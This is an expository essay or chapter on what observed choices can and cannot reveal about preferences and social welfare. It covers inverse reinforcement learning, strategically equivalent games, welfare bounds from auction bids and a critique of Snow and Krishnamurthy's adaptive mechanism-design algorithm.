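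Suppose the two bidders in the first-price example are risk-averse, and each maximises the expected square root of its gain. The same calculation gives v = b + G(b)/(2g(b)) = 1.5b. Bids that are uniform on [0, 1/2] therefore fit risk-neutral bidders with values up to 1 and risk-averse bidders with values up to 0.75 equally well, and collecting more bids from this auction would not help distinguish the two. But a seller who switches to a second-price auction should set a reserve price of 0.50 if the bidders are risk-neutral and 0.375 if they are risk-averse. Choosing 0.50 when they are risk-averse would reduce revenue by about 8%.

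In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result about inverse reinforcement learning. They describe an agent as a goal combined with a possibly faulty way of turning goals into actions. Behaviour reveals only the combination. Suppose a driver takes the highway whenever the toll is below €4 and the back road otherwise. The highway may be worth €4 more to the driver, who picks the option they prefer. The driver may instead prefer the back road, enjoy paying tolls, and always pick the option they like less. Or they may want nothing and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations predict the same choice at every toll, so observing more choices cannot distinguish them.

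Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two explanations, even if they seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. Turning a maximiser of some goal into a minimiser of its opposite takes hardly any extra description. Forges and Minelli's proof that rich enough choices determine an agent's ranking depends on the assumption that the agent chooses what it likes best.

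Analysts respond by adding assumptions about goals, errors or both. The mildest assumption is that agents prefer more money to less. This rules out the driver who enjoys tolls, and in auctions the only unknown left about a bidder's preferences is how much they value the item. It doesn't rule out ordinary mistakes.

Another assumption is that mistakes are random, and rarer when they would lose the agent more utility. In a common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βu), where u is its utility and β measures how reliably the agent chooses. If a driver choosing between two roads takes the untolled highway on 73% of days, β times the difference in utility between the roads is about 1. The driver could have a strong preference for the highway but choose carelessly, or have a weak preference and choose carefully. Tolls can distinguish these cases by measuring the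 preference in money. If a €1 toll brings the share down to 50%, the highway is worth €1 more to the driver than the other road. But if the driver habitually underestimates delays on the highway, that €1 includes the effect of the mistake, because the model treats only random variation as error.

A third approach is to measure errors where the goals are known and assume that people make the same errors elsewhere. Nisan and Noti did this by dividing their estimates for players who were usually in last place by 1.37 and making similar corrections for the other positions, which improved accuracy significantly. They caution that this is the most improvement one could expect, because the corrections came from the same players whose values they were estimating. We can't tell from companies' bids on Bing whether they overbid like volunteers in a laboratory.

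The distinction affects which player gets the better position. If a player who values a click at 21 overbids in the typical way, the regret-based method estimates their value at about 29, as it would for a player with that value who bids well. A designer who relied on that estimate would give the player a better position than a rival who actually values a click at 27.

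## Can behaviour show whether an outcome is good for everyone?

Even if agents make no mistakes and a designer can observe their choices under any toll or subsidy, the designer can't tell from those choices whether the outcome is good for the group. An agent's choices show how much better off it is with one action than with another while the others' actions stay the same. Social welfare also depends on how much the agent gains or loses when the others change their actions, and the agent's choices don't show this because it doesn't choose what the others do.

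### Two games with the same incentives

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Game A in the table below is a standard version. Game B is the same, except that each player's payoff is 4 lower whenever the other player cooperates. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| What the players do | Game A | Total | Game B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | −1, −1 | −2 |
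| Only player 1 cooperates | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 5, 0 | 5 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |

In both games, a player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 by defecting if the other defects, so both players defect. Mutual defection is the worst of the four outcomes for social welfare in game A, but the only socially optimal one in game B.

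Payments don't help the designer tell the games apart. Write cᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for an amount added to agent i's utility that depends only on the others' actions a₋ᵢ. If the designer charges agent i a payment tᵢ, its gain from switching from action aᵢ to action aᵢ′ is

[uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) + cᵢ(a₋ᵢ) − tᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] − [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + cᵢ(a₋ᵢ) − tᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]

and cᵢ cancels out whatever the payments are. Suppose the designer fines each defector 3. Both players now cooperate in either game, which raises the total from 2 to 6 in game A and lowers it from 2 to −2 in game B. The designer sees the same behaviour before and after the fine in both.

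Watching agents learn doesn't reveal cᵢ either if they learn by comparing their own actions. Regret measures how much better an agent would have done with a different action if the others had behaved the same way, so cᵢ cancels out.

### The nonstrategic component

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if each player's utilities in the two games differ by an amount that depends only on the other players' actions. They isolate the part of a player's payoff that depends only on others' actions, called the nonstrategic component, by averaging the payoff over the player's own actions. In game A, the average is 4 if the other player cooperates (from 3 and 5) and 0.5 if the other defects (from 0 and 1). Subtracting these averages leaves −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting against a cooperator, and −0.5 and +0.5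 against a defector. Game B leaves the same remainder, which alone determines the equilibria.

Candogan and colleagues prove that any game with a pure equilibrium has a strategically equivalent game in which the pure equilibria are exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes. They first shift the payoffs so that every player gets zero in every pure equilibrium. A player who deviates alone from an equilibrium then gets zero or less. They then subtract a large number from a player's payoff whenever the others' actions are not part of any pure equilibrium. In every outcome that is not a pure equilibrium, all players now get zero or less and at least one gets less than zero, so the pure equilibria also have the highest total payoff.

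It is just as easy to choose utilities that make an equilibrium worse for everyone than another outcome. Given an equilibrium and any outcome in which every player acts differently, we can add a large bonus to each player's payoff whenever the others act as they do in that second outcome. Everyone is then better off there than in the equilibrium, but nobody's incentives have changed. Without restrictions on the utilities, equilibrium play is therefore always compatible both with the best possible outcome and with a bad one. Snow and Krishnamurthy's Pareto gap measures only how far the observed play is from being compatible with the best possible outcome.

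Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, asked what else could change without affecting the equilibria. He considered rules that convert each player's payoff in each outcome into a new one, and proved that the only rules that preserve the equilibria of every game are those that multiply all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and add amounts that depend only on the other players' actions.

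In practice the designer often knows less than this, because it sees only one equilibrium, not how agents would respond to everything the others might do. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes the extreme case, in which any equilibrium is compatible with payoffs of zero for everyone in every outcome. If agents choose at random but favour better actions in a known way, the frequencies of their choices are more informative. Even then, an analyst can recover an agent's average reward for each action only up to a constant, according to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026).

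### Mosquito nets in Kenya

In *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2019) show how much this can matter for a real policy. They used data from eleven villages in rural Kenya, where an experiment had offered households mosquito nets at randomly varied prices. Households were more likely to buy a net if they expected more of their neighbours to buy one.

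Suppose that extra purchases in a village raise the amount a household would pay for a mosquito net by €1. There are at least two possible reasons. People may like to do what their neighbours do, which makes owning a net more attractive. Or they may fear that their neighbours' nets will drive mosquitoes towards unprotected homes, which makes going without a net worse. Either owning a net has become €1 better, going without has become €1 worse, or the €1 is split between the two.

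An analyst can predict how many nets people would buy with a subsidy without knowing which explanation is right. But if only poor households can get the subsidy, households that don't qualify and don't buy a net lose nothing under the first explanation and are worse off under the second. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated the effect of such a subsidy on total welfare and found that the same choices were consistent with values ranging from negative to positive.

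This problem wouldn't arise if neighbours had no influence on each other. A cheaper net would then leave the utility of going without one unchanged, so the analyst could set that utility to zero and measure everything else against it. With spillovers, it changes as more neighbours buy. Bhattacharya and colleagues can still calculate bounds on welfare. The bounds are wider when neighbours have more influence and when the subsidy changes the share of buyers by more. They shrink to a single number if the analyst assumes, for example, that neighbours' purchases affect only buyers, but the analyst can't confirm that assumption from people's choices. The researchers suggest surveying people about their beliefs to separate the explanations.

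### Whose gain counts for more?

Even without externalities, it can be unclear which policy is best because utilities have no common unit. Suppose Ana's utility is 1 higher under policy X than under policy Y, and Ben's is 2 higher under Y, so the total is higher under Y. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 3, the total is higher under X, although Ana would make all the same choices. The 3 is an example of the positive multiplier in Tewolde's theorem, which we cannot determine by observing Ana's or Ben's behaviour.

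Pareto optimality avoids this difficulty, because multiplying a person's utility doesn't change which outcomes that person prefers. But it doesn't avoid the problem of the nonstrategic component. In game A, every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto optimal, while in game B, mutual defection is the only Pareto optimal outcome.

Measuring gains in money still leaves open how to weigh one person's gain against another's. Suppose one free place in a fast lane is worth €10 to a rich driver and €6 to a poor one. Total value in money is highest if the rich driver gets it. But if an extra euro does the poor driver twice as much good, the place benefits the poor driver more, by 12 to 10, and the poor driver should get it. Each driver's choices show how that driver trades time against money, but not how much a euro matters to one driver compared with the other. Counting every euro equally is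 a value judgement, and so is any other set of weights.

### Auctions in which losers don't care who wins

The simplest way to learn about welfare from behaviour is to find a setting without externalities. In a simple auction, a losing bidder pays nothing and, by assumption, doesn't care who wins. Its utility from losing is therefore zero whatever the others do, which removes the unknown amount cᵢ. With quasi-linear utility, values inferred from bids are in a common unit, so the designer can add them up and check whether the item went to the bidder who valued it most. The designer needs no data beyond the bids, but the method works only if losing bidders really don't care who wins.

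Suppose two firms each bid up to €10 million for a patent in a second-price auction. Each might expect to earn €10 million from the patent and lose nothing if its rival wins. Or each might expect to earn €2 million from it and lose €8 million if its rival wins. Winning is worth €10 million more than losing in both cases, so the bids are the same. But compared with nobody owning the patent, a sale creates €10 million of value for the firms in the first case and destroys €6 million in the second.

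### Measuring the effect on others

If agents do affect each other, the designer can sometimes measure the effect directly. In the two-road example, a driver lost €3 when a second car joined the highway. The designer couldn't learn this from the tolls, but a traffic sensor might show that the second car delays the first by 15 minutes. The designer can learn the value of a minute from drivers' decisions, such as whether they pay for a faster route when traffic is steady. If a minute is worth €0.20 to the driver, the delay costs 15 × €0.20 = €3.

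Sensors would also distinguish the version in which the highway congests from the one in which the back road does, and some methods set tolls using measured congestion. The designer must still know which physical effects matter, because a delay sensor won't detect noise or crash risk. Drivers' route choices also can't show how much their cars bother the people who live beside the road.

### Choices over whole outcomes

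Another solution is to let people choose what everyone does, not just what they do themselves. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) did this for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They point out that standard measures of what consumers gain from a product take the number of other users as given and miss any harm to people who don't use it.

The researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told the students that an offer would later be drawn at random and made only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. They then asked about switching off the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. Some students were willing to pay for this rather than be paid. The table gives users' average valuations from the team's policy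 brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

| What the user is valuing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Their own access, with everyone else still using it | $55 | $47 |
| Their own access, with other students also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Access for all participating students, themselves included | −$24 | −$6 |

A designer who watched only individual decisions would conclude that TikTok is worth $55 to the average user, even though that user would pay $24 to have it switched off for everyone on campus. Together, these figures imply that being the only student without TikTok is $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. Users' decisions about their own accounts can't reveal that loss, because one person quitting doesn't make the others quit.

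Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more to have them switched off, which is direct evidence that the platforms harm non-users. In a survey of the same students, 57% wanted to live in a world without TikTok and 58% in one without Instagram, compared with only 5% for a maps app, the comparison product. The result for Instagram users is less clear than the average suggests, since only 46% of them placed a negative value on having it on campus. Results from four weeks among college students may also be a poor guide to the effects of a permanent ban for everyone.

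Offers to pay others for changing their behaviour can provide similar information. They can distinguish games A and B, which the players' own actions could not. In game A, the other player's cooperation is worth 3 or 4 to a player, depending on what that player does. Each would therefore gain by promising the other 2.50 for cooperating, and if both make the promise, cooperating becomes the best action for both. In game B, the other player's cooperation is worth 0 or −1, so neither would pay for it.

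Offers can also be misleading. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses a game in which two drivers head towards each other to illustrate a problem that Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie had identified. Welfare is highest if driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2 respectively, a total of 3. But driver 1 can promise to pay driver 2 an extra 20 in that outcome. Because swerving could now mean paying 20, going straight is always better for driver 1, so driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 gets 2, driver 2 gets 0, and nobody pays the 20. An observer who took the promise as a sign that driver 1 wanted that outcome would be wrong, because driver 1 made the promise to avoid it.

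Geffner and colleagues prevent such manipulation by limiting players to small promises in each round and continuing only if everyone agrees. They prove that, in nearly all games, players can then reach any division of the maximum welfare that leaves each of them better off than in the original equilibrium. The players may still fail to agree on one of these divisions, and the model assumes they know each other's payoffs.

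Repeated interaction can have a similar effect even without payments. In game A, patient players may keep cooperating because each expects the other to retaliate against a defection. In game B, mutual cooperation is worse for both players than mutual defection, so the threat of retaliation could not sustain it. Behaviour in the two games is therefore identical only if agents take the others' actions as given. Votes also give information about whole outcomes, though a vote between two options doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one.

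### Bounding welfare from bids

In an auction without externalities, a designer can prove that welfare is above a certain level without working out any bidder's value. The proof starts from the price of anarchy, which compares welfare in the worst equilibrium with the highest possible welfare. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) proves that every equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction achieves at least 63% of the highest possible welfare, whatever the distributions of the bidders' values.

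In *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015) define a distributional price of anarchy, which is the worst case across only those value distributions and equilibria that could have produced the observed bids. They derive a bound on this worst case but don't calculate it exactly.

For a first-price auction, let Tᵢ be the average of the highest bid among bidder i's rivals. Let μ be the largest Tᵢ divided by the average revenue. A bidder in equilibrium can't gain by changing its bid, so if it has a high value v but a low expected gain u, its rivals must be bidding high. Otherwise it could win cheaply. Considering every alternative bid gives

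u + Tᵢ/μ ≥ v × (1 − e^(−μ))/μ

Hoy and colleagues apply this inequality to the bidder who should win and average over all the bidders' possible values. Since no Tᵢ is greater than μ times the revenue, the average of Tᵢ/μ is at most the revenue. Social welfare is the bidders' gains plus revenue, so it is at least (1 − e^(−μ))/μ times the optimum. The designer can calculate μ from bids alone.

In the earlier example, two bidders' bids are uniform on [0, 1/2]. A rival's bid averages 1/4 and the higher bid averages 1/3, so μ is 3/4 and the guarantee is 70%. Recovering the values, as in the previous section, would show that the item always goes to the bidder who values it more, so welfare is 100% of the optimum. The guarantee is lower because it doesn't rely on a formula that assigns exactly one value to each bid.

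*First Price Auction is 1−1/e² Efficient* (2022) later proved that every equilibrium of this type of auction achieves at least 86% of the optimum. Hoy and colleagues' formula can't guarantee more than 79% when there are two or more bidders, because μ is then at least 1/2. Their approach is more useful for auctions that have weak worst-case guarantees or none, such as Bing's advert auction. There, Tᵢ becomes the average price per click at which an advertiser could have obtained each possible share of the clicks.

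Hoy and colleagues analysed a week of Bing auctions for eleven search phrases. The guarantee was between 78% and 83% of the highest possible welfare for nine of them, and 51% and 32% for the other two. The paper describes the average as approximately 80%, but the eleven figures average 73%, and their median is 79%. No worst-case guarantee exists for Bing's version of the auction, because it ranks adverts by a score that can differ from their quality. Even if the score always matched quality, the worst-case guarantee would be only about 34%.

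The method also needs less data than estimating values does. Cutting its statistical error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many auctions, whereas the same improvement in estimating values from first-price bids takes at least 1,000 times as many. The method still assumes quasi-linear utility, independent values, a single value per click for each advertiser, and bids that all come from the same equilibrium.

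The equilibrium assumption is doubtful for Bing, where Nekipelov and colleagues found that many listings fitted their model only if the advertisers had substantial regret. Such regret weakens the guarantee, because each bidder's shortfall from its best response must be subtracted from the bound. The assumption that there are no externalities is also questionable. If a shop loses customers whenever a rival's advert appears above its own, its bids partly reflect the value of keeping the rival out, as in the patent example. The advertisers could then all be better off with fewer adverts, even in auctions with high bids and a reassuring value of μ.

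## How can a mechanism be tuned from equilibrium play alone?

Hoy and colleagues could derive a welfare guarantee from bids because bids are amounts of money. A driver's choice of road or a firm's choice of transmission power isn't expressed in money. Snow and Krishnamurthy propose a method for designers who see only such choices.

The designer sets the mechanism parameter φ, observes how the agents play, and measures the Pareto gap, which is how far their play is from passing a revealed-preference test of social optimality. The designer then changes φ in a direction that seems likely to reduce the gap, and repeats the process. *Adaptive Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2024) introduced the method for agents who each pick one action with certainty. The 2026 version extends it to agents who randomise, and to designers who see only a sample of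 each agent's actions.

### Probing agents with limits

Suppose two firms share a radio band, and a regulator charges firm 1 €3 per unit of transmission power and firm 2 €4. These two prices make up φ. A firm gains 8*a* − *a*²/2 euros from using *a* units of power and loses €4 to interference for each unit the other firm uses. The regulator doesn't know these gains or losses. Each firm raises its power until another unit is worth no more than the price it pays, so firm 1 uses 5 units and firm 2 uses 4.

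Afriat's test needs purchases made under several budgets, and the regulator similarly needs to see the firms choose under several limits. It keeps the prices fixed and caps each firm's power first at 4 units and then at 7. Under the lower cap, both firms use 4 units. Under the higher cap, they use 5 and 4 as before. Snow and Krishnamurthy call these temporary limits probes.

They describe the limit on agent i in probe t with a function gᵢᵗ, which is zero at the limit and negative within it. Forges and Minelli used the same kind of function. In the example, the two functions are a − 4 and a − 7. If an agent randomises, the designer averages gᵢᵗ over the actions in its strategy.

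All the limits on one agent must be shifted copies of each other. For example, a cap of 7 is a cap of 4 shifted up by 3 units. For a shopper, this would mean changing the budget while keeping prices the same. The designer can meet this condition by choosing one limit and shifting it by random amounts.

### From the test to the Pareto gap

Write μᵢˢ for agent i's strategy in probe s. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, the observed strategies maximise the sum of some set of utility functions in every probe exactly when there are numbers uᵢᵗ and λᵢᵗ, with every λᵢᵗ positive, such that for each agent i and all probes s and t

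uᵢˢ ≤ uᵢᵗ + λᵢᵗ gᵢᵗ(μᵢˢ)

The utility functions in the theorem are concave and locally non-satiated, but they need not be the agents' real ones.

When s and t are the same probe, the two u terms cancel, and the inequality requires gᵢᵗ(μᵢᵗ) to be at least zero. Agents cannot exceed their limits, so they pass only if they reach every limit. Under the cap of 7, firm 1 leaves 2 units unused and firm 2 leaves 3, so both fail. Unused power counts as a mistake in this test because the proof assumes that utilities increase with the agents' actions.

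The Pareto gap is the smallest r, zero or more, that makes the inequalities solvable after the designer adds it to every gᵢᵗ:

uᵢˢ ≤ uᵢᵗ + λᵢᵗ (gᵢᵗ(μᵢˢ) + r)

Because firm 2 has unused power, r must be at least 3. Setting every u to 0 and every λ to 1 satisfies the inequalities with r = 3, so the gap is 3. For any fixed r the inequalities are linear, and a computer can find the smallest r by trying higher and lower values. In the 2024 version, r was not multiplied by λ. Shrinking all the u and λ in proportion would then shrink r too, so the measure had no meaningful minimum unless the designer also set a floor for λ.

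The gap is measured in the units of whatever the limits restrict, such as power, rather than in utility or money. Snow and Krishnamurthy relate it to a relaxed form of GARP that ignores differences smaller than a fixed amount. Afriat's cost-efficiency index is similar, but ignores differences smaller than a fixed share of the agent's spending.

### One update of the prices

The regulator doesn't know the firms' utilities, so it can't calculate how the gap depends on the prices and has to try different prices and measure the gap at each. One way is to raise and lower each parameter separately, which takes two measurements per parameter, as *An overview of SPSA* (2020) explains. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the parameters at once, in a random direction, and needs two measurements however many parameters there are. *Cyclic Stochastic Optimization* (2017)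 cites a 1992 paper by James Spall for the method.

Using fewer measurements matters because the agents must play under every probe for each one. With seven parameters and ten probes, one update takes 20 observed equilibria with SPSA and 140 without it.

In the example, the regulator tosses a coin for each price to decide whether to raise or lower it by €0.50. Suppose the result is to raise firm 1's price and lower firm 2's. The regulator tries that combination and then the opposite.

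| Trial | Prices | Power under the cap of 7 | Pareto gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the chosen direction | €3.50, €3.50 | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5 |
| In the opposite direction | €2.50, €4.50 | 5.5, 3.5 | 3.5 |

Let Δⱼ be +1 if the coin says to raise price j and −1 if it says to lower it, and let c be the size of the change. The estimated slope of the gap L with respect to price j is

[L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)] / (2cΔⱼ)

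This gives a slope of (2.5 − 3.5)/(2 × 0.5 × 1) = −1 for firm 1's price and +1 for firm 2's. The regulator multiplies the slopes by a step size, here 0.5, and subtracts the results from the original prices, so both prices become €3.50. The regulator then adds a small random number to each, say 0.02 and −0.05, to get €3.52 and €3.45. If a price falls outside the permitted range, the regulator moves it to the nearest limit. The gap at the new prices is 2.52, down from 3.

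The update raised firm 1's price even though a small change in that price, with firm 2's price fixed, would not have affected the gap, because firm 2 had more unused power. If both coins had landed on "raise", the regulator would have tried prices of €3.50 and €4.50, then €2.50 and €3.50, and estimated both slopes as +1. Averaged over all possible tosses, the estimates are 0 for firm 1 and +1 for firm 2, which are the true slopes. A single update can therefore move a price the wrong way, but these errors tend to cancel out over many updates.

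### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The designer gradually reduces both the size of the trial changes and the size of the updates. *Cyclic Stochastic Optimization* explains that smaller trial changes bring the estimate closer to the true slope on average, but also make it more sensitive to measurement noise. Smaller updates limit the effect of that noise.

The random numbers added at the end of each update let φ escape a local minimum, where every small change in φ raises the gap although a very different φ would lower it. These numbers too shrink over time, but slowly enough for the search to keep exploring.

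By Theorem 2, φ converges in probability to the set of mechanisms with the smallest possible gap as the number of updates and the number of actions sampled from each strategy both grow without limit. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a designer can't use it to decide how many updates are enough.

The theorem assumes that φ stays within a bounded range and that the same φ always produces the same pattern of play. Each agent's utility must be concave and increasing in its own action, and the utilities and limits must be three times differentiable. The proof also needs the gap to vary smoothly with φ, which Snow and Krishnamurthy present as a consequence of these assumptions. In the example, the gap depends on whichever firm has more unused power, so it has a kink where the two prices are equal. The firms' utilities also don't always increase with power, so the example lies outside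 the theorem. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that the algorithm may still work without some of the smoothness.

### A group test that each agent takes alone

Each agent has its own u and λ in the inequalities, and its limits depend only on its own action, so the test of the group splits into a separate test for each agent. If every agent passes, the proof of Theorem 1 constructs a utility function for each that also depends only on that agent's own action. Without externalities, agents who each maximize their own utility also maximize the sum of utilities. The regulator can therefore conclude from a zero gap that the firms' play would be socially optimal if they didn't interfere with each other, but can't determine from it whether they do interfere.

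Even as a test of individual agents, it has little power. The earlier shopper's purchases of rice and flour contradicted each other because prices changed and the two budget lines crossed, but shifted copies of one limit never cross. If the budget changes but prices don't, a shopper who always spends everything can't violate GARP, whatever they buy. For the same reason, agents who always use their limits in full have a Pareto gap of zero, whichever actions on the limit they choose.

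Theorem 2 assumes that each agent's utility increases with its own action, so agents in equilibrium always go up to their limits. If those limits are of the kind Theorem 1 requires, the gap is zero under every mechanism, and the theory leaves the designer with nothing to minimise.

The gap is positive when agents stop short of their limits, as the two firms do because power costs them money. If the agents don't randomise, the gap equals the largest amount that any agent leaves unused in any probe. The designer reduces it by getting agents to do more of whatever the limits restrict, whether or not that is good for the group. The table shows what this means for the two firms under the cap of 7.

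| Prices | Power used | Pareto gap | Sum of firms' utilities | Welfare, including payments to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3, €4 | 5, 4 | 3 | −€15.50 | €15.50 |
| €4, €4 | 4, 4 | 3 | −€16 | €16 |
| €1, €1 | 7, 7 | 0 | −€7 | €7 |

Welfare is highest when both firms pay €4 per unit, the harm that a unit causes the other firm. The search moves away from these prices and can stop only when both are €1 or less. At those prices, the firms use all the power they are allowed, and welfare is less than half its maximum.

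At any given price, the firms would use the same amounts of power even if interference did no harm, since neither controls the interference it suffers. The gaps would also be the same. But without that harm, welfare would be €63 at prices of €1 and €48 at prices of €4, so the low prices would be better. This is the problem of strategically equivalent games again, and the regulator can't solve it by measuring the gap.

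### Corollary 1 and what it leaves out

The test shows only that some utility functions fit, but Snow and Krishnamurthy go further in Corollary 1. They state that the algorithm finds a socially optimal mechanism if the smallest possible gap is zero, and that "no mechanism inducing social optimality exists" if it is positive.

Both halves can fail in the example. Prices of €1 give a gap of zero, but the firms' play is far from optimal under their real utilities. Now suppose the law prevents the regulator from charging less than €2. The smallest gap it can reach is 1, since each firm uses 6 of the 7 units at a price of €2. According to the corollary, no permitted mechanism leads to a social optimum. But prices of €4 do lead to one if the regulator's revenue counts towards social welfare. Snow and Krishnamurthy allow for this by suggesting that a seller can be one of the agents, with revenue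 as its utility.

The test misses this optimum because the best outcome requires the firms to hold back, and the test counts any unused allowance as a departure from optimality. This makes it especially unsuitable for problems such as pollution or congestion, where restraint is often the goal.

The example doesn't meet the corollary's assumptions because each firm's utility falls once it uses too much power. But an example that met them would always have a gap of zero, and the second half of the corollary would never apply.

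In 2024, Snow and Krishnamurthy argued differently that a good mechanism exists. They assumed that some φ turns the game into a potential game, in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own action, and stated that equilibrium play is then automatically socially optimal. But equilibrium play in such a game maximises that function, which may differ from welfare. For example, the two firms play a potential game at every price, but under the cap of 7 only prices of €4 lead to the best outcome. The 2026 version no longer uses this argument.

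Even a designer who knew the real utilities couldn't use this definition of optimality to choose between mechanisms, because it compares outcomes only under the current φ. In the first version of the two-road example, a €5 toll sends both drivers to the back road, where they get €8 in total. No other choice of roads would give the drivers a higher total under that toll, so the outcome is socially optimal for them. The same is true when a €2 toll puts one driver on each road. Yet welfare including the toll revenue is €8 in the first case and €12 in the second. If the road authority were counted as an agent, the outcome under the €5 toll would no longer be optimal, because moving one driver to the highway would raise the total from €8 to €12.

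When introducing their wireless example, Snow and Krishnamurthy also use the symbol for the Pareto gap to mean the difference between the highest possible welfare and actual welfare. A designer would like to know this difference, but the algorithm doesn't estimate it. For the two firms under the cap of 7, the welfare shortfall is zero at prices of €4, although the Pareto gap is 3. At prices of €1, the shortfall is €9 and the Pareto gap is zero.

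### Two simulations

Snow and Krishnamurthy tested the algorithm on simulated agents whose utility functions they wrote and hid from the algorithm. In the first simulation, four firms share a radio band. Each firm values a strong signal relative to noise and interference, and pays a price per unit of power that rises with the total power in use. The regulator adjusts two parameters, the base price and how steeply the price rises with total power. For each setting, the regulator observes the firms under ten probes.

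The firms choose among 25 power levels by a logit rule, which makes better options more likely but gives every option some chance. This is not a Nash equilibrium in the usual sense. Because no firm always uses its full limit, the gap can't reach zero as long as the firms respect their limits.

In this simulated game, the algorithm reduced the Pareto gap over 1,000 updates while welfare (the firms' total utility) rose, both steadily. Snow and Krishnamurthy conclude that the designer can improve welfare without observing utilities.

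But welfare here means the sum of the firms' utilities after paying the regulator, and it excludes the regulator's revenue. A regulator could produce both trends just by cutting its prices. Firms would use more of their allowance, which reduces the gap, and pay less for each unit. In the two-firm example, cutting the prices from €3 and €4 to €1 raises the firms' total utility from −€15.50 to −€7, while welfare including payments falls from €15.50 to €7.

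Snow and Krishnamurthy plot the gap and the welfare but not the prices, so it isn't clear how much of the increase in welfare came from lower payments. Adding the payments back would help to answer this, as would a comparison with the highest possible welfare, which a researcher can calculate in a simulation because the utilities are known.

The number of observations required is also a practical obstacle. Each update compares two settings under ten probes, so 1,000 updates require 20,000 equilibria. A regulator who could observe one equilibrium a day would need about 55 years.

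The second simulation is a standard model of three firms that pollute a river. Firm i chooses a level of activity xᵢ, which also determines its pollution, and earns a profit of

[d₁ − d₂√(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢxᵢ] xᵢ

The market price falls as the firms' total output rises, at a rate set by d₂. A local authority can adjust d₂ and each firm's two cost parameters, seven parameters in all. It also limits pollution at two monitoring stations, and probes the firms by randomly varying how much each firm's activity counts towards these limits.

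Snow and Krishnamurthy ran this simulation 200 times from random starting points, with ten probes per setting. In every run, the gap reached zero in fewer than 30 updates, using fewer than 600 observed equilibria. The single run they reported in 2024 took 59 updates and used a slightly different profit formula.

The search method's speed is encouraging, but a zero gap doesn't mean the outcome is good for everyone it affects. The three firms are the only agents, so social welfare leaves out customers and people who live by the river. The firms harm each other by lowering the market price, so the outcome with the highest total profit is the one a cartel would choose. A zero gap also requires the firms to pollute right up to the limit in every probe.

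Theorem 1 doesn't strictly cover this game, because it requires a separate limit for each agent and these limits apply to the firms' combined pollution. The random changes also tilt the limits instead of shifting them, so two limits can cross. The firms' choices under different limits can then contradict each other, which makes the test more demanding. But passing it would still show only that some utility functions fit the firms' choices.

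One sign that the algorithm may have helped the firms is that d₂ fell from 0.198 to 0.018 in the 2024 run, which greatly reduced the harm that each firm's production did to the others. With less of this externality, selfish choices come closer to maximising total profit. However, this was only one run, and the other six parameters moved in different directions.

### When the designer sees only a sample of actions

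When agents randomise, the designer sees their actions but not the probabilities behind them. By observing each agent N times in each probe, the designer can calculate a sample gap from the observed frequencies. Snow and Krishnamurthy give a lower bound on the probability that the true gap is at most the expected sample gap plus a chosen margin.

Suppose there are four agents and ten probes, the values of the limit functions span a range of 1, and the designer accepts a margin of 0.1. With 100 observations of each agent in each probe, the bound is close to zero, so it is useless. With 500, it is about 96%. Each update would then require 10,000 rounds of play, because the designer compares two settings and needs 500 rounds for each of the ten probes under each setting.

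The robust version of the algorithm is for designers who can't collect so much data. The designer considers every set of strategies within a Wasserstein distance ε of the observed frequencies and tries to keep the gap small even in the worst case. This distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. If a firm used 6 units every time the regulator looked, a strategy of using 5 units one time in ten and 6 otherwise is at a distance of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

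There are infinitely many strategies, so the computer starts with a few. It finds the u and λ that work best for these, searches for the strategy whose constraint the current solution violates most, adds that strategy and solves again. It stops when no violation is larger than a tolerance δ.

The guaranteed limit on the number of rounds is very high, growing in proportion to (1/δ + 1)^(2Tn+2) for n agents and T probes. With three agents, five probes and a tolerance δ of 0.1, this expression is 11³², or about 2 × 10³³. But in simulations of that size, Snow and Krishnamurthy found that the procedure needed no more than eight rounds on average. The simulated agents only divided a budget between two goods, and their utilities didn't depend on each other's choices, so the result is only weak evidence of how fast the procedure would be in a more complicated game.

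If the true strategies lie within ε of the observed ones, the true gap is no larger than the robust one. Snow and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that a designer doesn't know whether this condition holds, and leave the choice of ε to future work. They also state that the algorithm still converges to the mechanism with the smallest true gap. That doesn't follow from the guarantee, because minimising an upper limit on the gap doesn't necessarily minimise the gap itself.

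A designer may also see only part of what each agent does, such as a group's total consumption and a few of each member's purchases. For this case, Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest adapting a test by Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, in which a computer searches for a way to divide the remaining consumption among the members that is consistent with Pareto optimality.

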